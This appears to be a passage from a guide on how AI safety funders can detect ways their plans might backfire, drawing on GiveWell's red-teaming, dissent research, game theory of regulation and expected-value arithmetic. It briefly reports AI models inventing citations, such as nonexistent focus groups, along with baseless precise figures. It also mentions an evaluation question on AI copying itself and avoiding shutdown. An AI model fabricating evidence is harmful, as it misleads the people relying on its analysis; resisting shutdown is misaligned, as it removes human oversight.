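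The number of problems a red team finds is a poor measure of its worth, because one problem can matter far more than the rest. At GiveWell, checking disease estimates against several sources accounts for about $34 million of the $37 million added and $14 million of the $20 million prevented. GiveWell directed more than $29 million to malaria programmes in Chad after finding that its usual source greatly underestimated malaria there. It also decided not to renew a $20 million net campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra, where it had overestimated the disease. The other 13 problems together account for about $3 million added and $6 million prevented. For example, GiveWell now thinks that 25–30% of young children would use nets from other sources, which cuts the estimated value of net campaigns by 20–25%, but this did not change any grants.

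This is unusually specific evidence at the third level of the ladder, changed decisions. Whether more children survived as a result depends on whether the new disease estimates are better than the old ones. They plausibly are, but nobody has checked them against deaths.

It is weaker evidence about backfire, because nearly all the corrections concerned size. A net campaign that does 20% less good than expected still does good. Three of the concerns were about possible harm:

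- Payments for vaccination might replace parents' own reasons for vaccinating. When the payments stop, fewer parents might vaccinate than if the programme had never existed. GiveWell had put off this question and now considers that a mistake. Its best guess is a small decline, which lowers the estimated value of the programme by 10–30% in new states and has made it somewhat less likely to support expansion.
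- Large campaigns might weaken the routine services through which clinics hand out the same nets and supplements. In September 2025, GiveWell recommended a grant to help Côte d'Ivoire and two Nigerian states move vitamin A from campaigns to routine services.
- One newer type of net might increase malaria in places that use certain indoor insecticide sprays. GiveWell found evidence of this while studying how programmes interact.

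None of these persuaded GiveWell that a top charity does more harm than good. The red team also missed at least one problem. A critic later argued that the pooled trials behind the vitamin A estimate show substantial publication bias, meaning researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

The follow-up scores progress on each of the 14 issues out of 10, with scores ranging from 4 to 8. The work on how GiveWell's grants affect other funders scored 5, because GiveWell postponed most of it when the United States cut its foreign aid. For AI safety, this issue might be the most important of the 14, because a project could displace a better one.

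A foundation would find it harder to red-team the licensing campaign than GiveWell did to red-team its charities. GiveWell's researchers could compare one table of death rates with another, and because GiveWell makes similar grants every year, it could use a correction within months. The foundation could not make a similar comparison for a regulator that does not exist yet. But it could easily copy two parts of GiveWell's exercise by publishing a prediction of how much the findings will matter and committing to a date for checking it.

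### AI models as critics

Most small funders can't spare forty weeks of staff time. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a version that takes much less, which GiveWell tried on six grant areas between May and September 2025. Staff gave an AI model GiveWell's report on a programme, some internal documents and a 15- to 20-page summary of the academic literature compiled by another AI tool. They prompted the model to draft 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether each was already in the report, estimate how much it mattered, and keep the best 15. GiveWell's researchers then reviewed the results.

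The process took about 75 minutes of human time per report, with 15 minutes spent preparing the material and an hour reading the output. GiveWell tried Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and found ChatGPT 5 Pro the most consistently useful.

About 15% of the criticisms were useful, or roughly two in a typical list of 15. The rest were unlikely to affect the conclusion or were based on a misunderstanding of the research. Across the six areas, GiveWell's researchers picked out 17 issues to investigate, six of which they had not already considered. By December 2025, their informal impression was that about 30% of criticisms were relevant, mainly because newer models made up less, but they had not repeated the test systematically.

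The evidence that the models invented could be convincing. One model argued that free chlorine dispensers might give local officials less reason to invest in piped water, and cited 2024 focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that do not seem to have existed. The concern was reasonable, and GiveWell thinks that delaying piped water by even two years could do substantial damage. The models also attached precise figures to their criticisms, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, with no solid basis.

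Several of the useful criticisms were about harm. Chlorine can react with organic matter to form compounds that may cause cancer or affect pregnancies. Extra doses of malaria vaccine could take up staff time that clinics need for measles vaccination. Families whose children receive malaria medicine might stop using their nets. Side effects, displacement and a false sense of security occur in many fields, so a model trained on text from many fields can probably suggest how they might apply to a new plan, but someone who knows the plan has to judge whether they do.

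The models also added less where GiveWell had already done more research. They rarely raised anything new about mosquito nets, one of the subjects it has studied most, but on syphilis they pointed to studies that staff had not yet read. That is encouraging for AI strategy, where there is far less research. However, GiveWell had specialists who could throw out 85% of the criticisms in an hour, and a foundation new to AI policy might not have them.

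All three models are now more than a year old, and there is little evidence on their successors. A 2026 forum post, *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, attributes the poor results to asking a single model to do everything at once. It describes dividing the work among several AI agents. Some investigated one narrow question each, one checked every citation, one tested how the criticisms affected GiveWell's own spreadsheet, and others argued against the criticisms. For water chlorination, 28 of 31 criticisms survived, at a cost of about $30.

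That success rate of about 90% is not comparable with GiveWell's 15%. GiveWell's researchers decided which criticisms were useful, whereas AI agents did the filtering in the new test, and the post's author admits the filters may have been too permissive. Commenters asked whether the improvement came from using a different model, and whether GiveWell's published findings had leaked into the analysis. A GiveWell employee replied that GiveWell had since built its own multi-agent system, which performed better than the original, but gave no figures. A fair test would have the same specialists judge both sets of criticisms without knowing which system produced each one.

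### Experiments on structured analysis

GiveWell's exercise had no control group, but researchers have run controlled experiments on some structured analytic techniques. Intelligence agencies use these step-by-step procedures, which are meant to stop an analyst from settling on an answer too early. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, for which the UK Ministry of Defence provides a worked example. The analyst lists the possible explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

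Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested this technique in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018). One group of intelligence analysts, recently trained in the technique, used it to estimate the probabilities of several hypotheses. Another group from the same cohort had no such training and could use any method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Simple arithmetic helped much more, cutting the average error by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts.

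The experiment is only indirect evidence about red-teaming, because it used an artificial problem with a calculable answer and the analysts were weighing evidence, not looking for flaws in someone else's plan. But it shows that experienced people can follow a sensible-looking procedure, feel more rigorous and end up no more accurate.

Evidence from real intelligence work is weaker. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), Artner, Girven and Bruce of the RAND Corporation found that American agencies did not systematically evaluate the techniques they were teaching. RAND's pilot review found that intelligence reports using the techniques generally covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications. This result is at the first level of the ladder, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects that needed broader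 treatment anyway.

*Restructuring structured analytic techniques in intelligence* (Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) explains how a technique of this kind could make judgement worse. Many biases have an opposite, so a procedure that pushes everyone away from overconfidence will push some people into underconfidence. Breaking a judgement into many steps also gives analysts more chances to be inconsistent. Similarly, a red team whose only task is to find flaws may talk a director out of a good plan. GiveWell recognised that its list of problems might be skewed towards the negative and tried to correct for it. The exercise added more grants than it removed, probably in part because GiveWell had also asked where it was underestimating a programme.

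### A model of weak safety rules

A red cell has to work out how other parties will respond to a plan, and game theory is one way to do this. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, and the companies agree how to share the revenue. The developer then decides how safe to make its model, and the specialist decides how much safety to add.

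Let s₀ be the safety of the model when the developer hands it over and s₁ the safety of the final product. In the simplest version, customers pay more for safer products, so revenue equals s₁. Safety gets more expensive the more of it a company adds, so the developer spends s₀² and the specialist spends (s₁ − s₀)². If they share the revenue equally, their profits are:

- developer: ½s₁ − s₀²
- specialist: ½s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

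Without regulation, the specialist earns the most by adding 0.25 to the product's safety level, whatever level it starts from. The developer knows this and earns the most by also providing 0.25. The final product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The developer can stop spending on safety. The specialist then has to raise safety from 0 to 0.49 by itself, which costs it 0.2401. Its share of the revenue is 0.245, so it is still slightly better off complying than leaving the market. The developer also receives 0.245 and has spent nothing, so it earns more than it did before the rule. The final product has a safety level of 0.49, which is lower than it would have been without the rule.

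The developer could do this only because the rule guarantees that someone else will do the work. Without the rule, if the developer had provided no safety, the specialist would have stopped at 0.25 and the developer's share would have fallen to 0.125. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so a rule set at 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 has no effect.

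The published example gives the same two safety levels, 0.50 and 0.49, but lets the companies bargain over the revenue. Laufer and colleagues also proved more generally that, with costs of this form and both companies receiving some of the revenue, there is always a minimum for the specialist alone that reduces safety, and it is below the level the companies would have reached without regulation. The researchers then solved nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which the companies also invest in performance, and found the same effect when the minimum was just below the unregulated level.

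In this model, the remedy is to regulate both companies. If the developer has to reach a safety of 0.5 and the specialist 1, the final product has a safety of 1 and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. An agreement between them would not be enough, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding less safety than it had promised.

These conclusions depend most on the assumption that customers pay for safety. If they did not, neither company in the simple version of the model would provide any safety without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce it. Customers are more likely to pay to avoid wrong answers from a medical product than to reduce a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that nobody evades the rule.

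Another assumption is that safety added later is as good as safety built in at the start. A company that makes software for hospitals can restrict the subjects its product will discuss, but it may be unable to remove a dangerous ability from the underlying model. If so, moving safety work from the developer to the specialist would do more damage than calculated. Laufer and colleagues use no data from real companies, so their result can't predict what a particular law will do, but it is a reason to examine a bill closely.

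The bill in the licensing example applies to developers, so it avoids this problem as drafted. But lobbyists could get it amended to put the duties on the hospitals and banks that adapt the models. The campaigners might see this as a partial victory and keep supporting the bill, even though the result could be worse than no law. A red team could go through the most likely amendments in advance and work out which would make the bill harmful.

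### Tabletop exercises

A model with two companies leaves out governments that panic, misread each other or change their minds. In tabletop exercises, people play those governments. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of advanced AI, teams play governments and technology companies and make decisions over several rounds, while facilitators decide the consequences.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, international agreements often emerged but were hard to maintain, and cybersecurity had a large influence on the outcome. The evidence is the experience of the people who ran the games, and it can't show whether players made better decisions afterwards or whether real governments would behave the same way. The designers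 also had to decide how quickly AI advances in the game and what a team gains by being first, and those rules may account for much of the racing.

Organisers have also used exercises to develop scenarios. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 of them when it wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed account of how very rapid AI progress might unfold. Participants can suggest moves that a lone author would not think of, but this does not show that the resulting scenario is accurate.

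Some controlled evidence suggests that acting out a conflict predicts the parties' decisions better than thinking about it. In *Role thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked people to predict the decisions made in nine conflicts. Participants who tried to imagine themselves in each party's position were right 31–33% of the time, hardly better than the 28% expected from guessing. When groups of students took on the roles and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. This suggests that the foundation should have people play out the response to its law instead of asking one analyst to imagine it. Expecting 60% accuracy would be optimistic, though, because participants chose from a short list of possible decisions, and nobody can write such a list for the next decade of AI policy.

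An exercise about the licensing law would also need a comparison. If the players pass the law and the game ends in catastrophe, the foundation has learned little, because the game might have ended that way without the law. It could run the same scenario with different groups, include the law in half of the games, and ask every player to write down the reason for each important move. With only a few games of each kind, a difference in outcomes could easily be chance, so the written reasons would be more useful. If the people playing developers moved their work abroad in several games and gave the law as the reason, the foundation would know which assumption to investigate first.

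## Seeking out people who disagree

Members of a red team criticise a plan because they were asked to, and may privately think the licensing campaign is a good idea. Someone who really believes the campaign would do harm may have spent years collecting reasons, and will still hold that view after the meeting. Psychologists have compared such authentic dissenters with people who only play the part, and have also studied how disagreement affects a group when the dissenter is wrong.

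### How dissent helps a group decide

A dissenter may know something that the group does not. A former official might tell the foundation that her agency lost most of its engineers to industry within two years, which bears on whether a regulator could recognise a dangerous model. Disagreement also affects how the others use what they already know, because people who all arrive with the same preference can agree at once without comparing their reasons.

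Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, separated these two effects. Groups of three students acted as an airline's selection committee and chose one of four candidates for a pilot's job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. Each student saw every good point of the weaker candidates but only two of their six bad ones. For the best candidate, each student saw all the bad points but only some of the good ones. A group could therefore identify the best candidate only by combining its members' information.

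The students first chose a candidate privately, and the researchers then grouped them partly by those choices. The analysis covers 135 groups.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed and all of them were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed and one of them was right | 42 | 62% |
| All three had the full information | 19 | 100% |

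Nobody in the 46 groups in the second row started with the right answer, yet these groups found it more often than the unanimous ones. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in the unanimous groups. In one unanimous group, the members saw that they all preferred the same candidate and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts about the four candidates. Having a lone dissenter helped about as much as having all three members prefer different candidates.

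The benefit of a dissenter who is wrong is less certain. The difference between 7% and 26% only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers could not assign students to groups entirely at random. Stasser and Titus, who introduced this kind of task in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. In their study, 12% of divided groups chose correctly, compared with 24% of the others. But they tried to create disagreement by giving people different information, which did not reliably produce it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead used the preferences that students actually stated.

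Even in the later experiment, about three-quarters of the groups with a wrong dissenter chose the wrong candidate. The students also knew that one candidate was clearly the best and that together they had the facts to identify him. A foundation's staff have no such assurance about a licensing law, and may share a false belief that discussion won't correct.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, prefers a real critic to an appointed one. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments that explain why, and tells the story of the Catholic Church's devil's advocate. The Church created the office in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished the traditional role in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited one of her fiercest critics, the journalist Christopher Hitchens,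 to give evidence against her, but decided that his argument was irrelevant.

In the first experiment, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favoured a low sum and saw messages that seemed to come from the other three, though the researchers had written them in advance. In some groups, one of the others argued for a high sum. The arguments were always the same, but participants learned either that they were the person's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked for them. Afterwards, participants who had faced a real dissenter listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the position they already held.

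Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tried to improve on the devil's advocate by testing three versions against an authentic dissenter. In every version, groups discussed a management problem while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections. Participants did not know the first advocate's real view, knew that the second disagreed with what she was arguing, and knew that the third believed it. Those who faced the authentic dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who faced any of the three advocates. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a part because they cannot change that person's mind. If she is right, a foundation that invites a real critic of licensing should not introduce him as a devil's advocate.

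*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports a similar result for 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies. Groups that have settled on one option tend to look for information that supports it. Real differences of opinion did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did, and the effect depended partly on how confident the groups were.

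The main evidence for assigned devil's advocates is a 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that earlier research had found the same for groups, compared with relying on expert advice without any conflict. Another technique, dialectical inquiry, requires the critic to propose a rival plan as well as attack the first one. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared the two techniques in 25 groups. The groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

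These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Schwenk asked whether a devil's advocate is better than no critic, and Nemeth asked whether one is as good as a real dissenter. An advocate could easily be better than nothing and worse than a real dissenter. The researchers also measured different things. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, and having more of them may not lead to a better decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that part of the benefit in Schwenk's studies may have come from structured discussion.

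Nemeth's scripts also gave the advocate every argument the real dissenter had. In an ordinary meeting, an employee who has to attack the licensing bill at short notice will lack the knowledge of a lawyer who has opposed such bills for ten years. The experiments don't measure this advantage of real dissenters, which may be the largest one for a foundation.

A group can also combine real disagreement with a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds. Groups put less additional money into a losing option if their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. This could help or hurt, since a group can also give up too early on a good option that has had bad luck.

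If a foundation can't find anyone who disagrees, it can at least put substantial work into simulating disagreement. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes how the investment firm Finchwood Capital does this. After the firm has decided to buy a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth thinks this is about as close as a firm can get to authentic dissent without a dissenter, but she gives no figures on whether the firm's investments did better.

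### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people who disagree also matters, because a plan may need only one supporter to go ahead. Suppose that five foundations could each fund the licensing campaign, and that the campaign would do harm. Each studies it separately and has a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that it would help. With only one foundation, the chance of the campaign going ahead would be 20%. With five, the campaign is stopped only if all of them judge it correctly, and the chance of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of it going ahead is therefore about 67%.

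Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their remedies is a majority vote, in which nobody acts unless most of those who could act are in favour. In the example, three of the five foundations would have to make the same mistake, which has about a 6% chance of happening.

The vote has a drawback, which depends on how easily people can recognise a good plan. The table gives the chance that the campaign goes ahead under three rules.

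| The campaign | One supporter is enough | Three of five must agree | All five must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful; each foundation has a 20% chance of favouring it | 67% | 6% | 0.03% |
| Good; each has an 80% chance of favouring it | 99.97% | 94% | 33% |
| Good but hard to appreciate; each has a 30% chance of favouring it | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |

A majority vote does little harm to a good plan whose merits are fairly clear, but it usually blocks one whose merits are hard to see. This is a problem for AI safety because a vote among AI researchers 20 years ago would probably have gone against funding the field at all. If each dissenter had a veto, even a clearly good plan would fail two times out of three (last column), which is a reason not to give them one.

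These figures hold only if the foundations make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same consultant's report, they will tend to be wrong together, and a vote adds almost nothing. A vote also doesn't reflect how much is at stake, since three foundations might expect a small benefit while the other two expect a disaster.

A foundation can learn from the others without holding a vote. Suppose it thinks, before anyone has studied the campaign, that the campaign is equally likely to be good or harmful. It then decides in favour and finds out that the other four decided against. With the 20% and 80% figures from the first two rows, the chance that the campaign is harmful is now about 98%. This holds only if the four decided against the campaign because they thought it would do harm. If they had run out of money, their refusals aren't evidence about the campaign, so the foundation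 has to ask for their reasons.

### Who is left to ask

A foundation that consults only its own field will hear too few objections. Suppose 100 informed people have thought about the licensing law and 60 expect it to do harm. Half of the 40 supporters go on to work in AI safety, but only one in 20 of the opponents does. The field then contains 20 supporters and three opponents. A survey of the field would find 87% in favour, although most informed people oppose the law.

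In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) shows how much disagreement remains in the field and what the field lacks. Between March 2023 and February 2024, he interviewed 17 AI safety experts. He asked each which research or other activity would do most to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity's long-term potential), whether that work could backfire, and what big mistakes the field had made.

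McLean often asked about backfire in terms of whether the work could speed up AI capabilities. Many interviewees objected to this framing, since almost any useful safety research might do so and giving up safety research was hardly an option. Ajeya Cotra, one of the 17 interviewees, opposed work that makes AI more powerful without making it easier to understand or control, but thought work that greatly improves understanding was worth doing even if it also speeds up progress. McLean had worried about such work, but the interviews persuaded him that it is good on average.

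However, safety work can backfire in ways other than speeding up AI progress. Six interviewees favoured mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a neural network produces its results, and two were against it. Interpretability results could also give false reassurance about a dangerous model, but a researcher asked only about capabilities would have no reason to mention this. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, did accept that public campaigning could turn AI safety into a partisan issue, but she thought the benefits were greater.

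Interviewees did not agree on the field's mistakes. They criticised it for relying on abstract theory, being insular, adding to the race between the leading AI companies by supporting them, and ignoring policy for too long. Three wanted to slow AI development, while others thought the campaign for a pause was a mistake. Elmore thought much of the field's behind-the-scenes work had done more harm than good.

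So a foundation can find real dissent about methods within the field, but it is much less likely to find dissent about the premises. Everyone McLean approached accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He also couldn't get an interview with anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential AI safety organisation that many of his interviewees criticised.

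### A procedure for consulting dissenters

For the licensing campaign, four groups of people are likely to hold opposing views for different reasons:

- People who declined to fund or join the campaign. They have already studied it, and some of them may have expected it to do harm.
- People who left AI safety organisations or regulators. They know how such places work from the inside and no longer need to defend them, though some may have a grudge.
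- People whom the law would bind, such as engineers and lawyers at AI companies. They have an obvious interest in calling it harmful, but they also know how their employers would respond to it.
- Critics outside the field, such as civil liberties lawyers or AI researchers who consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

An interested party's specific predictions about a policy are more useful than its overall opinion of it. The foundation learns little if a company lawyer says that licensing would be a disaster. But if she says that her company would stop giving outside researchers early access to its models, the foundation can ask those researchers whether this is plausible.

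As with a pre-mortem, the foundation should ask before it commits any money. Each person should first answer alone and in writing, because people who compare preferences too early may stop looking for reasons. The staff who wrote the plan should then meet at least some of the dissenters. If Nemeth is right, the staff will think harder when they can try to persuade someone in person.

The foundation should ask "If this law passes, will a catastrophe be more or less likely than if we had done nothing, and why?" rather than "Do you have any concerns?", which invites minor complaints about the budget. It should then ask what the person would expect to see in the first two years if their answer is right. An objector who expects developers to move abroad, for example, can describe early signs that staff can look for later.

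The foundation should record each objection in the dissenter's own words and let the dissenter correct it. It should also record how it chose the person, whether the person expects net harm or net benefit, and who refused to take part. Staff should write beside each objection what they changed, or why they changed nothing. This makes it harder to collect feedback and then ignore it, as Jonas Vollmer admitted doing, but staff can still reject the advice.

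Consultation can also damage a campaign, because a company that hears about the bill a year early can use that time to prepare its lobbyists. The foundation could reduce this risk by asking companies about licensing laws in general, though it would get less specific answers.

### The dispute over a mass movement

Some disputes about backfire take place in public. In September 2025 Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and is sympathetic to some safety work, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement for AI safety would probably do more harm than good. He describes several ways this could happen.

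The first is that causes with more popular appeal could capture the movement. Arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to draw large crowds to protests, so organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies.

A movement is also slow to change its demands. Leicht thinks the right AI policy changes as the technology does. If campaigners had rallied people around a pause at GPT-4's level, he says, the demand would already be unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. There is no similarly visible measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and some apparent victories could do harm, for example if companies stopped releasing advanced models and used them only internally.

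His other objections are about credibility. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes this was partly because senators thought public opposition to the ban was genuine. If opponents could trace that opposition to AI safety funders, politicians might dismiss all of it, even the part that would have existed without the funding. Protesters could also discredit the experts who advise governments. Leicht accepts that radical activists can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart, which would be hard when the same funders pay for both. He would prefer small organisations with a narrow constituency, such as artists concerned about copyright.

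PauseAI, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI, makes the opposite case in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. It argues that expert advice fails because politicians gain nothing by following it. A member of the European Parliament told the group she agreed with it but could not act without public support. PauseAI says it has spent only $600,000 since 2023 and has an organised presence in more than 15 countries. Those figures measure activity, and a volunteer commenting on the post says their chapter is still setting up ways to track which actions work.

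Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, has replied to the related objection that even the environmental movement may not have done more good than harm. He called this probably the best argument against PauseAI, but answered that the default path is even riskier and that abolitionists, suffragettes and civil rights campaigners are more encouraging precedents.

People are more willing to gamble when the default outcome is bad, but a movement could still make that outcome worse. The historical comparison is weak evidence for either side, because each can choose the movements that suit its case.

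Evidence on specific mechanisms is more useful. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes research by Social Change Lab on Insulate Britain, a group that blocked main roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the group's tactics, but the researchers credit it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab also warns that violence can bring down a whole movement. Together, these findings support Leicht's point that radicals' effect depends on circumstances, and the Insulate Britain case counts against assuming that unpopular protests always backfire. PauseAI's US branch shares the worry about polarisation and tries to keep its message acceptable to both parties.

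The two sides disagree most about what would happen without a movement. Leicht thinks enough public support for AI regulation already exists, so a movement has a lot to lose. PauseAI thinks this support has no effect until someone organises it. A funder could test part of this disagreement by asking legislators, without naming any campaign, why they voted as they did on recent AI bills and whether they would discount letters from an organised group.

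*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a position between the two. It recommends working with existing public anger about AI and warns against telling people that their worries about data centres are mistaken. This approach might make the movement more popular, but it does little to address Leicht's fear of capture.

### Adversarial collaboration

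In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds, whereas in a public dispute each side chooses which arguments to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, organised such a collaboration on AI risk in 2023. Rosenberg, Karger, Morris and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

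Some of the 22 participants were experts who were worried about AI. The rest were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The two groups debated for about eight weeks and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their views. At the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither side had moved substantially towards the other.

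Even good evidence would bring the two groups only slightly closer. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, which included extinction, large falls in population and very low wellbeing. Sceptics gave this a 30% chance and worried participants 40%, so much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come.

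This is a reason for a foundation to consult dissenters without aiming for agreement. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% may never agree on whether the licensing law is worthwhile, but they may agree on whether the regulator could hire enough engineers, which will become clear within a few years. A supporter and an opponent of the law could write such questions together and each predict the answers in advance.

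## Writing down the chance of harm

After a pre-mortem, a red team and a round of consultation, the foundation has a long list of ways its licensing campaign could do harm. It can't decide whether to go ahead from the list alone, because almost any campaign on this scale could do some harm. It also has to estimate how likely and how bad the harm would be, and weigh that against the expected benefit. If it then combines everything into one figure, that figure may not show the harm.

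### What one expected value hides

To calculate a plan's expected value, the planners multiply the size of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. Suppose the foundation measures results in units, where +1 is a small fixed cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe and −1 is an equal increase. Its staff settle on a 45% chance that the campaign achieves +10, a 35% chance that it has no effect, and a 20% chance that it backfires, at −15. The expected value is:

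(0.45 × 10) + (0.35 × 0) − (0.20 × 15) = 4.5 − 3.0 = +1.5

A board that sees only "+1.5" can't tell the campaign from two very different plans.

| Plan | Benefit | No effect | Harm | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on how to test AI models | 15% at +10 | 85% | none | +1.5 |
| Licensing campaign | 45% at +10 | 35% | 20% at −15 | +1.5 |
| Treaty putting all large AI models under one world body | 50% at +100 | none | 50% at −97 | +1.5 |

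At worst, the research wastes its budget. The treaty has enormous stakes and a roughly even chance of doing harm. If that chance is 51% instead of 50%, the treaty's expected value drops to about −0.5.

### The break-even harm probability

The same estimates show how wrong the staff can be about harm before the campaign stops being worthwhile. Let n be the chance of no effect, B the size of the benefit, L the size of the harm and h the harm probability. The chance of a benefit is whatever remains, so the expected value is:

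(1 − n − h) × B − h × L

This equals zero when:

h = (1 − n) × B ÷ (B + L)

For the campaign, that is 0.65 × 10 ÷ 25, or 26%. The staff estimated 20%, so an error of six percentage points would reverse the recommendation. Few people can tell a 20% risk from a 26% one, so the positive expected value is weak support for going ahead.

The formula keeps the chance of no effect fixed, so any increase in the chance of harm lowers the chance of a benefit by the same amount. This suits a worry about the regulator, because a weak regulator turns a helpful law into a harmful one. The formula is wrong for the worry that a failed campaign could turn one party against AI regulation, because the added chance of harm then comes out of the 35% chance of no effect. The chance of a benefit stays at 45%, and the break-even figure is 30%.

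A positive expected value also doesn't by itself justify the campaign, because the foundation could spend the $10 million on something else. If its next-best grant is worth +1 on the same scale, the campaign is the better choice only if the probability of harm is below 22%.

The break-even figure falls quickly as the harm gets larger:

| Size of the harm | Break-even harm probability |
|---|---|
| −5 | 43% |
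| −15 | 26% |
| −30 | 16% |
| −100 | 6% |

Kokotajlo and Oprea give a reason to take the bottom rows seriously. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, believe that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than the average one. *Counterproductive Altruism* finds that the arguments for this "heavy tail" of benefits can also support a heavy tail of harms. In that case, the worst projects would do orders of magnitude more damage than moderately harmful ones.

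An average can hide such a tail. The campaign's average harm of −15 might combine a 19% chance of −10 with a 1% chance of −110. If the worst case is −300 instead, the average harm becomes −24.5 and the break-even probability drops to just under 19%. The staff's unchanged 20% estimate of the chance of harm is now above that threshold. A heavy tail of benefits has the opposite effect. If the 45% chance of +10 were instead a 44% chance of +10 and a 1% chance of +300, the expected value would rise by almost three units. When both tails are heavy, the decision depends on two very small probabilities for which there is hardly any evidence.

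### What to put in the record

The harm probability covers only net harm, so it is lower than the chance that something goes wrong. For example, a licensing law that delayed some outside research but also kept three dangerous models off the market would have done some harm without backfiring.

An estimate of 20% is easier to check if the staff say where it comes from. Their record might look like this:

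| How the campaign could do net harm | Chance | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator approves dangerous models and customers trust its approval | 8% | Whether similar regulators have managed to keep their engineers |
| The parties split over the bill, and a later government ends testing that both had supported | 6% | Private answers from legislators in both parties |
| Companies keep new models for internal use, out of reach of independent researchers | 4% | Whether the bill covers internal use |
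| Something the staff have not thought of | 2% | Unknown |

The rows add up to 20% only if each possible future appears in only one row. If the law both splits the parties and creates a weak regulator, the staff should count that outcome only in the row for whichever does more damage.

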